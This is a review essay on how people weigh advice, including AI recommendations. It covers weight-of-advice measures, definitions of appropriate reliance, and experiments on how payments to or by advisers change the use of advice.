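# Reliance on AI Advice: Do Incentives and Expertise Cues Calibrate It?

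## How people take advice and what calibrated reliance means

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A radiologist sees a program's reading of a scan before signing the report, a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default, and someone with a legal worry asks a chatbot. The outcome depends on both how good the advice is and what the person does with it. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept advice although their own judgement would have been better, and underreliance when they reject or discount advice that would have improved the decision. Calibrated reliance, which much of the literature calls "appropriate reliance", means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and overriding it when it is not.

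Psychologists studied how people take advice from each other long before AI systems gave advice. They found in 2004 that people who committed money in advance to an expert adviser used the advice more and judged more accurately, while committing money to a novice had no such effect. Payments and signs of expertise might therefore also affect how people use advice from machines. But a payment or a credential can make people follow advice more often without making them better at choosing when to follow it, so these two effects need different measurements.

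### An answer, some advice, and a second answer

The standard experiment, which goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995, has two roles. The adviser gives a recommendation, and the decider, whom psychologists call the "judge", makes the final decision. The decider answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer to the same question, and then answers again. The decider can keep the first answer, adopt the advice or choose something in between. The adviser may be one person, several people or an algorithm, and need not justify the answer, as Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) explain in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*.

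When the answers are numbers, the two estimates show how far the advice moved the decider. Researchers express this as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In an example from *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), the decider first says 150, the adviser says 163, and the decider's final answer is 155. The decider has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of 0 means the decider did not move, 0.5 means the decider split the difference, and 1 means the decider fully adopted the advice. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It can also fall below 0 if the decider moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if the decider overshoots it, but this is rare.

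A typical experiment is the first of three in Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The computer then showed them each question again, with their own estimate and one it had picked at random from a pool of 50 earlier students' answers. They earned one shekel, about 30 US cents, for each final estimate with a smaller than average error. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. The advice still reduced the mean error from 56.2 years to 44.8.

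Whether 0.27 is too low depends on the best weight for the advice. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive that weight for a simple case in which both people's estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent. If the decider's error variance (the average squared distance from the truth) is D and the adviser's is A, the best weight is D / (D + A). This gives 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.75 when the decider's error variance is three times the adviser's. Yaniv's deciders and advisers were the same kind of students and about equally accurate. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated a best average weight of 0.44.

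This shortfall made the students' estimates only slightly less accurate. If each student had given the advice 0.17 more weight on every question, their errors would have shrunk by another 3 to 6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The formulas in Bednarik and Schultze help explain why. Suppose a decider is as accurate as the adviser but believes the adviser's error variance is three times their own. The decider then gives the advice a weight of 0.25, close to what Yaniv observed, and still cuts the error variance by 37.5%. Weighting both estimates equally would have cut it by 50%, so most of the benefit comes from considering a second opinion at all.

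### Why people discount advice

Egocentric discounting is psychologists' term for giving one's own estimate more weight than it deserves, and it occurs with more than history questions. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description gave no indication of quality, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Of the characteristics examined, only the description independently predicted how far people moved; age, gender and national culture had no detectable effect.

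Yaniv's explanation is that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but see only the adviser's conclusion, so their own answer seems better supported. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more reasons for their own answers. Consistent with this, the more accurate half of the students gave the advice a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, the knowledgeable students also gave less weight to advice the further it lay from their own estimate, from 0.33 for near advice down to 0.17 for distant advice. Yaniv found two other explanations, vanity and a wish to stay consistent with one's first answer, less convincing. The students answered in private and earned money for accuracy, and vanity alone would not explain why the weights varied with knowledge.

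A later experiment by Soll and Mannes (2011) did not support the explanation that people discount advice because they have less access to the adviser's reasons than to their own, so the question remains open. The doctoral thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests instead that people bring habits into the laboratory from a world where trusting the wrong person can do them serious harm. Caution that loses them a few shekels in an experiment with honest advisers may serve them well elsewhere. The low weights people give advice cannot by themselves confirm this account of what discounting is for, but it is a reason not to treat every refusal of advice as an error of reasoning.

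The mean weight also hides what individual people do. In the studies that Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed, the weights cluster at 0 (declining the advice), at 1 (adopting it) and in between (compromising). A mean of 0.3 could come from a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way, or from one in which three people in ten adopt the advice outright and seven ignore it. In their model, people first choose among these three responses and then, if they compromise, decide how far to move. In data from one well-known study of algorithmic advice, people's preference for algorithms over human advisers lay in the first choice, where they were more likely to adopt an algorithm's answer outright. Much AI advice is a yes or a no, which people can only adopt or decline.

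### A game show with a month's salary at stake

Students playing for small sums have little to lose by ignoring advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) analyses five seasons of *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), a Norwegian television show in which a contestant estimates odd quantities, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. The contestant wins a round by coming closer to the truth than the average of the viewers who play along on an app. Three times in an episode, the contestant can ask for another estimate from friends or family, from celebrities in the studio, or from viewers in the contestant's home town, whose answers the show averages. The contestant has to give an estimate first, as in the laboratory procedure, but can win up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000).

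Across 144 usable cases from 49 contestants, the mean weight of advice was 0.58, above equal weighting and well above the laboratory average of 0.39 from the meta-analysis. Contestants adopted the advice completely in 22% of cases and ignored it in 12%. In the laboratory studies used for comparison, people adopted advice 2 to 13% of the time and ignored it 25 to 60% of the time. Evidently, people do not discount advice in every situation.

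It is much less certain that the money explains the difference. Contestants saved their requests for rounds with more money at stake. In the last four seasons, nobody asked for advice in the opening round, and about 85% did in each of the final two. But in the final round, where the pot averaged 46,490 kroner, roughly a month's pay in Norway, the size of the pot was uncorrelated with the weight of advice (r = 0.001). That comparison included only 39 contestants, so it could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The show also differs from a laboratory in ways unrelated to money. Hundreds of thousands of people watch, contestants talk to some of their advisers face to face, they choose when to ask, and the questions are very hard. Difficulty alone might explain the difference, because two earlier experiments by Gino and Moore found weights of about 0.4 on easy questions and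 a little over 0.5 on difficult ones. Even with nothing at stake, general practitioners who estimated cancer risk for hypothetical patients gave a validated algorithm's advice a weight of 0.54.

Heavier use of advice also did not make the contestants noticeably more accurate. Their average error was 22% of the answer scale. It would have been the same if they had ignored all the advice or adopted all of it, and 21% if they had always averaged their own estimate with the adviser's. Contestant and adviser erred in the same direction in 117 of 147 cases, so combining their estimates left most of the error in place. Their errors largely lacked the independence that makes averaging so effective in theory.

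### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is an attitude or belief about the adviser, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of following the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) says that trust involves a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and that reliance concerns whether people act on what that party recommends. Either can occur without the other. A clerk may distrust a fraud-detection program but follow it because the office rules require it, and someone who trusts chatbots may still prefer to choose a pension plan alone.

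*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation (r = 0.425) between people's willingness to rely on an AI system, as measured by questionnaire, and how often they followed its recommendations. The questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that behaviour, and its correlation with how often people used the system's explanations was weaker (r = 0.26). Higher reported trust after a change to an AI system is therefore not enough to show that people's decisions changed.

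Counting how often people follow advice comes closer to measuring what matters, but it does not show whether they followed it on the right occasions. Doing so requires discrimination, the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Yaniv's third experiment gives some evidence of this ability. The computer generated advice by adding a fixed number of years to each student's own estimate or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it. Students gave the helpful advice somewhat more weight. For the knowledgeable half of the group, Yaniv reports weights of 0.27 to 0.33 for helpful advice and 0.18 to 0.29 for unhelpful advice. These students could tell the difference, but not well, and the average error of the whole group fell only from 65.6 to 63.4 years.

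### Four combinations of answer and advice

Most experiments with AI advice use questions with a right answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. The participant's first answer and the advice can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table uses the outcome names from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

| First answer | Advice | If the final answer is right | If the final answer is wrong |
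|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Reliance unknown | Rare: decider abandons a right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Rare: decider finds the answer alone | Reliance unknown if both gave the same answer |

When a decider's first answer matches the AI's advice, the final answer doesn't show whether they relied on the AI, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the two differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a simple measure, the reliance level, as the probability that the decider chooses the AI's answer when the human and AI recommendations differ. This measures how often the decider follows the AI in those cases, but by itself it doesn't show whether they followed it in the right ones.

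Two ratios do that between them. Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the decider switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the decider keeps the right answer.

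Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and neither is informative alone. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

Some researchers measure appropriate reliance differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) screened 729 search results for peer-reviewed experiments that measured it through behaviour. They kept 22 and found three views of what appropriate reliance is.

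The view they call traditional, used in 10 of the studies, compares the advice with the final answer and leaves out the first answer. It counts a wrong final answer as overreliance if the advice was wrong and as underreliance if the advice was right. Someone who starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it therefore counts as overreliant, even though the advice changed nothing. The appropriateness view, used in another 10 studies, avoids this mistake by using the two ratios above, but it requires the experimenter to collect a first answer. Of the 22 studies, 20 did so in at least one experiment, but in many workplaces the recommendation is already on the screen when a case opens.

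Only two studies take the dominance view, which comes from Cabitza and colleagues and concerns whether the AI's influence on the decider helped or harmed. It names all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, but the names can be confusing. For example, switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called "beneficial over-reliance", although it isn't overreliance on the ordinary definition. Experiments therefore can't safely be compared without knowing which definition each one uses. Raees and Papangelis also found many rate measures alongside these views, such as the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that people switch after seeing its advice, each reported by eight studies.

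### The same rate of reliance, different results

In a hypothetical example, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person answering the same questions alone has a 60% chance of being right on each one, whether the AI is right or wrong. On average, both are right on 48 questions, only the AI on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8.

A decider who always follows the AI gets 80 of 100 answers correct. Two other deciders each follow it in 80 cases and use their own judgement in the remaining 20, where they get 12 right. If one of them picks the 80 cases at random, the AI is right in 64 of them, for a total of 76 correct answers. The other follows the AI in exactly the 80 cases where it is right, for a total of 92, and misses only the 8 cases where both the AI and the decider are wrong.

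| What the decider does | Cases followed | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Follows in 80 cases, including all 20 where the AI is wrong | 80 | 0.75 | 0 | 72 |
| Follows in 80 cases picked at random | 80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 76 |
| Always follows | 100 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows in exactly the 80 cases where the AI is right | 80 | 1 | 1 | 92 |

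Three deciders who rely on advice at the same rate score 72, 76 and 92. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The range is wider because the calculation lets people correct all the AI's errors at one extreme and overrule only its correct answers at the other.

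A person who is less accurate than an AI and cannot tell its good recommendations from its bad ones does best to follow it every time. If the AI is 80% accurate, following it at random 80% of the time gives worse results. Calibrated reliance therefore does not mean matching one's rate of reliance to the AI's accuracy.

Accuracy can therefore also rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who follows this AI in half of the cases, at random, scores 70. A push to follow it in 80 cases, still at random, raises the score to 76. If the AI is right only half of the time, the same push lowers the score from 55 to 52. An experiment that reports only a rise in accuracy cannot show whether people learned when to follow the advice or just followed a good adviser more often.

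*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as people getting better at telling the two apart.

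The result also depends on the measure. Under the traditional view, the decider who always follows overrelies 20 times, once for each wrong recommendation. Under the appropriateness view, the number is 12, because in the other 8 cases the decider would have been wrong anyway. The reliance rate also depends on which cases are included. Under the definition from Guo and colleagues, which leaves out the 56 cases of agreement, the random follower has a reliance level of 80%, while the perfect chooser, who decides better, has a lower level of 73%.

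### When no one knows the right answer

All of these measures require a known correct answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers have also applied them where there is none. They criticize trust calibration, the aim of matching people's trust in a system to how trustworthy it is, which experimenters mostly test by observing reliance. Trust calibration assumes that someone can tell which outputs are correct and that the options and objectives are settled before the advice arrives. It also assumes a stable standard of comparison, although a system may change its user's beliefs, preferences or goals.

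Those conditions hold in what decision theorists call small worlds, where one can list the possible states and their consequences, but not in large worlds, where part of the difficulty is working out the options and aims. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. On any of the measures above, the hiker relied on the system correctly, but length was a poor criterion in a storm. Before consulting the tool, the hiker had also considered waiting, turning back or asking someone more experienced, but the recommendation dealt only with which path to take. Benk and Sokol argue that following an AI is a form of delegation, which is only one of several ways to handle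 uncertainty.

They do not think a more rigorous definition would fix the approach. The framework of Guo and colleagues, for instance, assumes the value of every outcome is known and uses an ideal decision-maker as its benchmark, so it too works only once someone has decided what the problem is.

The argument is conceptual and comes with no experiment. Its authors accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they admit that it is hard to persuade people to judge a decision by its process when the hiker ends up in hospital. Their criticism therefore leaves the laboratory results standing but limits them to small worlds, such as dates of historical events and scans with a confirmed diagnosis, which exclude a question to a chatbot about whether to leave a job. Raees and Papangelis, who favour the measures, similarly note that nearly all of the work concerns classification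 tasks with fixed answers, whereas the output of generative AI often has no single correct version.

### Three things called incentives

The word "incentive" causes as much trouble in this literature as "trust", because it covers three different flows of money.

An adviser can be paid a fixed fee or an amount that depends on how good the advice turns out to be. The second gives a human adviser a reason to take more care. Either kind of payment can affect the decision by improving the advice or by merely making the decider think better of it. Researchers who pay advisers and observe better decisions have to show which of these happened.

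Deciders sometimes have to give up money or something else to get advice. This influences whether they seek it at all, and those who do may differ from those who don't, for instance in how unsure they are. Contestants on the Norwegian show paid nothing for help, but they could use each source only once, so a request in an early round used up a source that might have been more valuable later. This limit probably helps explain why they held back their requests.

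Finally, the decider can earn money for correct decisions or lose it for wrong ones. This is accuracy pay, which Yaniv's students received a shekel at a time. Unlike a fee to the adviser, it rewards the decider directly for spotting a bad recommendation. It gives the decider a reason to think harder about the advice, but no new information for judging it. It also does not always favour more reliance, because a person who wants the bonus should follow advice that seems better than their own judgement and reject advice that seems worse.

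An advance payment, which the decider commits to the adviser before receiving any advice, belongs under two of these headings because it is income for the adviser and a price for the decider. The decider has already spent the money when the recommendation arrives, and the amount stays the same whether the final decision proves right or wrong. If such a payment changes how people use advice, it cannot be because it rewards them for being accurate.

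## Paying an expert before the advice is given

In an experiment on estimating backpack prices, Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004, *Improving judgement with prepaid expert advice*) found that committing money in advance can change how people use advice. They gave some deciders an expert adviser and others a novice. In part of the experiment, deciders earned money for accurate estimates and could share it with their adviser. Some decided the adviser's share before the task began, and others after they had finished.

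People who committed money to an expert in advance used the advice more, and their estimates became more accurate. Committing money to a novice had neither effect. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Giving advice more weight can improve an estimate when the adviser is an expert and worsen it when the adviser is a novice. Suppose the decider's and adviser's errors are independent and unbiased, and a payment raises the weight of advice from 0.4 to 0.6. If the decider's error variance is three times the expert's, the change lowers the final estimate's error variance from 41% to 28% of the decider's original variance. If the adviser is a novice with three times the decider's error variance, the same change raises it from 84% to 124%, which is worse than ignoring the advice. A payment that increased the use of any advice could therefore make estimates worse,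 but the deciders in the backpack experiment did not respond to payment in that way.

These participants were distinguishing between advisers rather than individual recommendations, so their greater accuracy is not evidence that they could tell good recommendations from bad ones. Better advice may also have contributed to the accuracy gain. Sniezek and colleagues found that expertise and the chance of a reward affected the quality of the advice as well as its use, and advisers who know in advance that they will be paid have a reason to try harder.

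The payment also differed from an ordinary fee because deciders chose the amount themselves and paid it out of a reward they had yet to earn. A decider whose estimates were poor therefore presumably gave up little. Sniezek and colleagues describe the relationship as a psychological "contract" about what each party contributes and receives, which is closer to a partnership than a purchase.

### Buying advice in a game of three doors

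Patt, Bowles and Cash (2006), in *Mechanisms for Enhancing the Credibility of an Adviser*, tested payment with low-income Zimbabweans who did not know their advisers. The participants played two rounds of the Monty Hall game. A prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the player can then stay or switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first pick is right only one time in three, but many people expect it to make no difference.

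In the opening round, players who had paid for advice on how to win were significantly more likely to follow it than players who had received it free. This difference persisted into the next round if the advice had appeared right, but shrank if it had appeared wrong.

One round is poor evidence about an adviser in this game, since even the best strategy loses a third of the time. Imagine a player who thinks it equally likely that switching wins two times in three and that it wins only half the time. After switching once, this player should change the probability of the two-in-three hypothesis from 50% to 40% if they lost, or to 57% if they won. A player who abandons the adviser after a single loss has overreacted, whether or not the advice cost money. Payment made the adviser somewhat more credible, but not enough to prevent this overreaction to an unlucky result.

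Patt and colleagues also tested aligned incentives, which give the adviser a stake in the decider's success. If people follow paid advisers because they expect them to take more care, aligned incentives should increase reliance on advice at least as much as payment in advance does. The study found only weak support for an effect of aligned incentives.

The comparison between buyers and recipients of free advice may be flawed. If players could decline to buy, those who paid may have been the ones who already wanted guidance, and they might have followed free advice just as readily. A later series of experiments addressed this problem.

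### A $4 fee for another student's guess

Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, saw another problem in the earlier work. When people pay an expert for advice, they may use it more either because it cost money or because they think it is good. She therefore removed expertise from her experiment.

Her 73 participants were students, none of them history majors, who estimated the dates of events in American history, such as the founding of NATO. They answered 15 questions alone, then again with the option of advice. They then did the same with a second set of 15. As in Yaniv's experiment, the advice was picked at random from 50 earlier students' answers, and participants knew this. The advice was free for one set and cost $4 for the other. About half of the participants were offered the free advice first. Every estimate within ten years of the true date earned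 40 cents.

Almost everyone (69 of 73) accepted the free advice, while 41 bought the paid advice. The mean weight of advice was 0.46 when it was free and 0.72 when it cost $4.

The $4 price was steep, since fifteen correct answers earned only $6. To break even, a buyer needed ten more correct answers than they would have managed alone. Buyers may therefore have had unusually low confidence in their own knowledge or unusually high confidence in the advice. The 0.46 figure covers nearly the whole group, but the 0.72 figure covers only the 56% who bought, so part of the gap could reflect selection bias, meaning differences in who bought the advice, rather than an effect of paying for it.

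Gino checked in several ways whether lower confidence among buyers could explain why they gave the advice more weight. For each question, participants had given a range of years that they were 90% sure contained the true date, with a wider range indicating lower confidence. The buyers' ranges did not differ detectably from those of people who declined to buy. Buyers also gave more weight to paid advice (about 0.73) than they had given to free advice (about 0.41). A regression that controlled for the width of each range still put the effect of paying at 0.25.

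These checks help but are not conclusive. A test with 73 people can miss a real difference in confidence, and someone might buy advice for one set of questions because that set looks hard. Gino calls the comparison of buyers with themselves the core test, but its reported degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people in the analysis, imply complete records from only about ten of the 41 buyers. The regression, which used 1,520 individual answers, is more convincing.

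In her next experiment, Gino removed the choice of whether to buy advice. All 88 participants received advice on both sets of questions and had to pay $4 for the advice on one set. They gave free advice a mean weight of 0.42 and paid advice a mean weight of 0.62. Selection therefore cannot explain the gap. Gino notes that the distinction between free and paid advice was almost purely nominal, since everyone did the same task for the same possible earnings.

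The effect may have depended partly on the contrast between the two prices, which the instructions announced at the start. On the first set of questions, people who had paid for the advice gave it 0.13 more weight than people who had received it free. On the second set, when each person had already experienced the other price, the difference was 0.27. Gino found no reliable effect of order, but 0.13 is probably the better estimate for settings where people see only one price.

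Her version of the weight of advice uses absolute distances, so it ignores direction, and she reduced every value above 1 to 1. In an example from the paper, someone first answers 1970, sees advice of 1965 and finally answers 1980. This person moved away from the advice, but the formula gives 2, which becomes 1, the score for full adoption. Such extreme values made up only 3% of the cases in the experiment with optional advice, and leaving them out slightly widened the gap, to 0.43 against 0.72.

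### More use is not always better use

Gino's advisers knew no more on average than the people they advised, so the best weight was about 0.5. People gave free advice close to that weight and gave paid advice more. If errors are independent and unbiased, giving an equal's advice a weight of w leaves w² + (1 − w)² of the error variance. The weight of 0.46 on free advice therefore removes 50% of the variance, while the weight of 0.72 on paid advice removes only 40%. In the experiment where everyone paid, the reductions are 49% with free advice and 47% with paid advice.

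This calculation is only a rough guide because it treats each mean as if everyone had used it on every question. It suggests that the paid-advice effect, Gino's term for the heavier use of advice that costs money, would have made these participants slightly less accurate, even without counting the $4. Sniezek's deciders gained from relying more on an expert's advice, but Gino's participants had much less to gain because they were already using their peers' advice about as much as they should.

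A fee also reduces the number of people who get any advice. In Gino's first experiment, people who bought the advice gave it more weight than people who got it free. But if we count those who declined it as giving it a weight of 0, the average weight over all 73 participants is 0.43 for free advice and 0.40 for paid advice.

Asking for payment in advance may also discourage buyers. Mugerman, Sade and Winter, in *Out-of-Pocket vs. Out-of-Investment in Financial Advisory Fees*, offered people a lottery with a 40% chance of the better of two assets. An adviser could raise that chance to 90%, an improvement worth 12 shekels on average, and participants stated the most they would pay for it. They offered 22% less when they had to pay before learning the outcome than when they could pay from the same account afterwards, although the fee did not depend on the outcome in either case. The experiment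 measured demand for advice, not its use, because participants received no recommendation to follow or reject. But it suggests that the advance payment Sniezek and colleagues found useful may make people less willing to hire an expert, even if it makes them attend to the advice.

### A coin toss decides who pays

In her third experiment, Gino tried to find out why payment works. She asked 168 people ten history questions and then offered them advice. Those who accepted would get it free if a coin landed tails and pay for it if the coin landed heads. The price was $1 for half of the participants and $2 for the rest. Each estimate within 1% of the true date earned 50 cents.

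This design is better than letting people buy advice or forcing them to pay for it, because everyone who received advice had agreed to the same gamble and only the coin flip determined who lost money.

| Possible price | People who wanted advice | Weight if the coin made it free | Weight if they had to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 44 of 84 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| $2 | 36 of 84 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Paying raised the weight of advice by 0.13 at the lower price and 0.18 at the higher one. The groups were small, with only 13 people receiving free advice in the $2 condition. Gino's tests of these differences treated the ten questions, rather than the people, as the units of analysis, which understates the uncertainty about how other people would behave. In a regression on all 800 answers that allowed for differences between people, the estimated effect of paying was 0.15.

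Gino attributes the effect to sunk costs, the tendency to let money that can't be recovered influence a decision. Someone who has paid for a concert ticket may go out in a storm when a person with a free ticket would stay at home. Similarly, ignoring advice after paying for it would mean admitting that the money was wasted. If this is right, people should use advice more when they pay more for it, and those who paid $2 did use it more than those who paid $1.

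The coin toss supports an effect of having paid, but the comparison of the two prices adds little evidence for sunk cost. People in the $2 condition who won the toss paid nothing, yet they gave the advice more weight than winners in the $1 condition (0.47 against 0.38). That difference fell just short of statistical significance, and sunk cost cannot explain it because neither group had paid. Perhaps people prepared to risk $2 were keener on advice from the start, or the higher price made the advice look better. If sunk cost were at work, the extra weight from paying should grow with the price. It was 0.13 at $1 and 0.18 at $2, but the interaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.45).

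Gino also considered whether people treat price as a sign of quality. Participants rated the accuracy of the advice for each question before giving their final estimates, and these ratings were almost uncorrelated with how much they used it (r = 0.02). She took this as evidence against the explanation. But it would be odd if people's opinion of advice didn't affect whether they used it, so the ratings may have measured that opinion badly. The coin toss is stronger evidence against it, because winners and losers had seen the same price and the result contained no information about the advice. Any effect of price as a sign of quality should therefore have been the same in both groups.

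A questionnaire on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, did not predict the use of advice either. Its statements included "After I bought the advice I resented it", which makes little sense to someone who received the advice for free, so the questionnaire is a weak test of whether people talk themselves into valuing what they have paid for.

Gino was the only author of these three experiments, and a replication by another laboratory would help. The Many Co-Authors website documents where the data behind studies came from and lets authors describe replications or explain decisions about retraction. Its entry for this article, *Paper #136*, contains no statement from Gino, which is evidence neither for nor against the data. The experiments with backpacks and three doors also found that payment increased the use of advice, but they are not replications of hers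 because they used different procedures and advisers.

### Advisers who earn a hundred dollars

High pay for advisers can also make people less willing to take their advice. Ronayne and Sgroi (2018), in *Ignoring Good Advice*, recruited 1,503 deciders online and asked them to guess a series of coin tosses and solve ten puzzles from a visual intelligence test. A higher score meant a higher chance of winning a 50-cent bonus. Participants could then replace their answers with another person's, and they learned exactly how this would change their chance of winning.

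Fewer than 3% of people accepted a worse set of answers, but people rejected a better set about a quarter of the time. They rejected better answers more often when the other person had scored well through skill than through luck. These rejections could not have been due to uncertainty about quality, the usual explanation for ignoring advice, because the experimenters had removed that uncertainty.

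Some participants learned that the adviser had received 50 cents, and others learned that it was $100. The larger sum reduced acceptance of good advice by 5.5 percentage points. Ronayne and Sgroi suggest that the size of the adviser's pay bothered people who turned down the $100 adviser. These people were probably not trying to deny the adviser money, because acceptance did not detectably change in another version where the adviser earned an extra 25 cents for every person who accepted the advice.

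The researchers attribute this partly to envy, which they measured with a questionnaire about participants' general envy. When the adviser had received 50 cents, the most envious participants were more likely to accept advice in the puzzle task, with a predicted rate of 93% against 71% for the least envious. They may have wanted to catch up. When the adviser had received $100, this association weakened and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The study assigned advisers at random, so the fall of 5.5 points is good evidence about the effect of pay. The explanation based on envy is less secure because participants' levels of envy were not randomly assigned.

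A survey of voters in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union found a similar pattern. *When Good Advice is Ignored* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports answers from 3,096 people on scales from 0 to 100. Voters who agreed ten points more strongly that experts earn too much rated expert advice about one point less influential on their own vote, after adjustment for whether they thought experts were objective and free of their own agendas. The association is small, and voters may resent experts' pay because they disagree with the experts.

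These results don't contradict Gino's, because the decider paid for the advice in her experiments and the experimenter paid in these. A person who only hears that an adviser is expensive wastes no money by ignoring the advice. Together, the results suggest that paying for advice increases its use because the decider bears the cost, and that an adviser's high income alone does not have the same effect.

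Ronayne and Sgroi also found that sunk costs can make people less likely to accept advice. They wrote a questionnaire to measure susceptibility to the sunk-cost fallacy. The least susceptible participants were predicted to accept good advice 21 percentage points more often than the most susceptible in the coin task, and 16 points more often in the puzzle task. These participants had invested effort in their own answers. Someone who pays for advice after working hard on a first estimate has invested in both, and it isn't obvious in advance which investment will influence them more.

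### Five explanations and what would test them

The explanations for why payment changes the use of advice need different experimental tests, because some require the decider to lose money and others require the adviser to gain it. In most real transactions both happen at once, so we can learn little about the cause from a doctor's fee or a consultant's invoice.

| Explanation | Must the decider bear the cost? | Must the adviser receive money? | What should remove the effect |
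|---|---|---|---|
| Price is a sign of quality | No, seeing the price is enough | No | Reliable information about how good the advice is |
| Sunk cost | Yes | No | A refund before the final decision |
| Obligation to the adviser | No | Yes | Sending the money to someone else |
| A better-motivated adviser | No | Yes | Collecting the advice before anyone mentions money |
| Envy, which lowers use | No | Yes | Keeping the adviser's pay secret |

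Gino's experiments rule out most of these explanations for her own results. The advisers had given their estimates long before, so the fee could not have motivated them. They received none of the $4, which the experimenter deducted from the participant's earnings, so the participant had nobody to feel obliged to. That leaves sunk cost, or something close to it such as a wish to win back the money. Payment can therefore increase the use of advice without any relationship between two people, though sunk cost may not explain the results of the other experiments.

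Aversion to waste does not easily explain the backpack results in particular. Someone who hates waste should be just as reluctant to waste money on a novice, yet committing money to novices had no effect. Deciders chose how much to commit, so they may have given novices too little for the loss to matter. Or payment may work differently when the adviser is a real partner who stands to gain. Deciders who committed money to an expert had entered into an agreement, and ignoring the expert afterwards would have meant breaking their side of it. A novice has less to contribute to such an agreement.

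The idea that people treat price as a sign of quality explains the backpack experiment poorly, because the deciders set the amount themselves and could learn little from it. It is more plausible for the Zimbabwean players, who had little other information. Their response to the opening round is also consistent with payment affecting belief. A belief that the adviser is good should weaken when the advice seems to fail, while a wish not to waste money already spent gives less reason for such a change. But disappointment might make anyone less willing to follow an adviser, so this is only weak evidence.

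A cleaner experiment would combine elements of these designs by randomizing separately whether the decider loses money and whether the adviser receives the same amount. People would use the advice more when the adviser had gained if obligation mattered, but not if only their own loss mattered. Collecting all the advice beforehand would keep its quality constant, and using both experts and novices would show whether expertise changes the effect.

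### Responsibility towards an adviser

Research on how organisations should pay advisers gives some support to the idea that the relationship matters. In *Designing incentives and performance measurement for advisors*, Gillenkirch, Ortner and colleagues (2023) ran a series of experiments with the standard procedure. The adviser earned either a fixed amount or an amount that depended on the adviser's own performance or the group's.

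Pay based on the group's performance changed how much deciders relied on advisers, but paying advisers for their own performance did not. A sense of responsibility accounted for the results. It was associated with a greater willingness to cooperate and, through it, with heavier reliance on the advice. Deciders' beliefs about whether pay improves advice did not account for the results. If the effect came from better-motivated advisers, individual performance pay should also have had an effect, since it too rewards good advice.

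The difference makes sense given who controls the adviser's income. An adviser paid for their own accuracy earns the same whatever the decider does with the advice, but one whose pay depends on the group loses money when the decider ignores good advice. However, the evidence that a sense of responsibility links pay to reliance comes from statistical models of what people reported feeling, which cannot rule out that some other attitude caused both the feeling and the reliance.

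This kind of responsibility can also make people follow advice they do not trust. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments on advice from people with a conflict of interest, such as a professional who earns more if the client takes a particular option. Disclosing the conflict could lower people's trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to comply with it, because people felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests.

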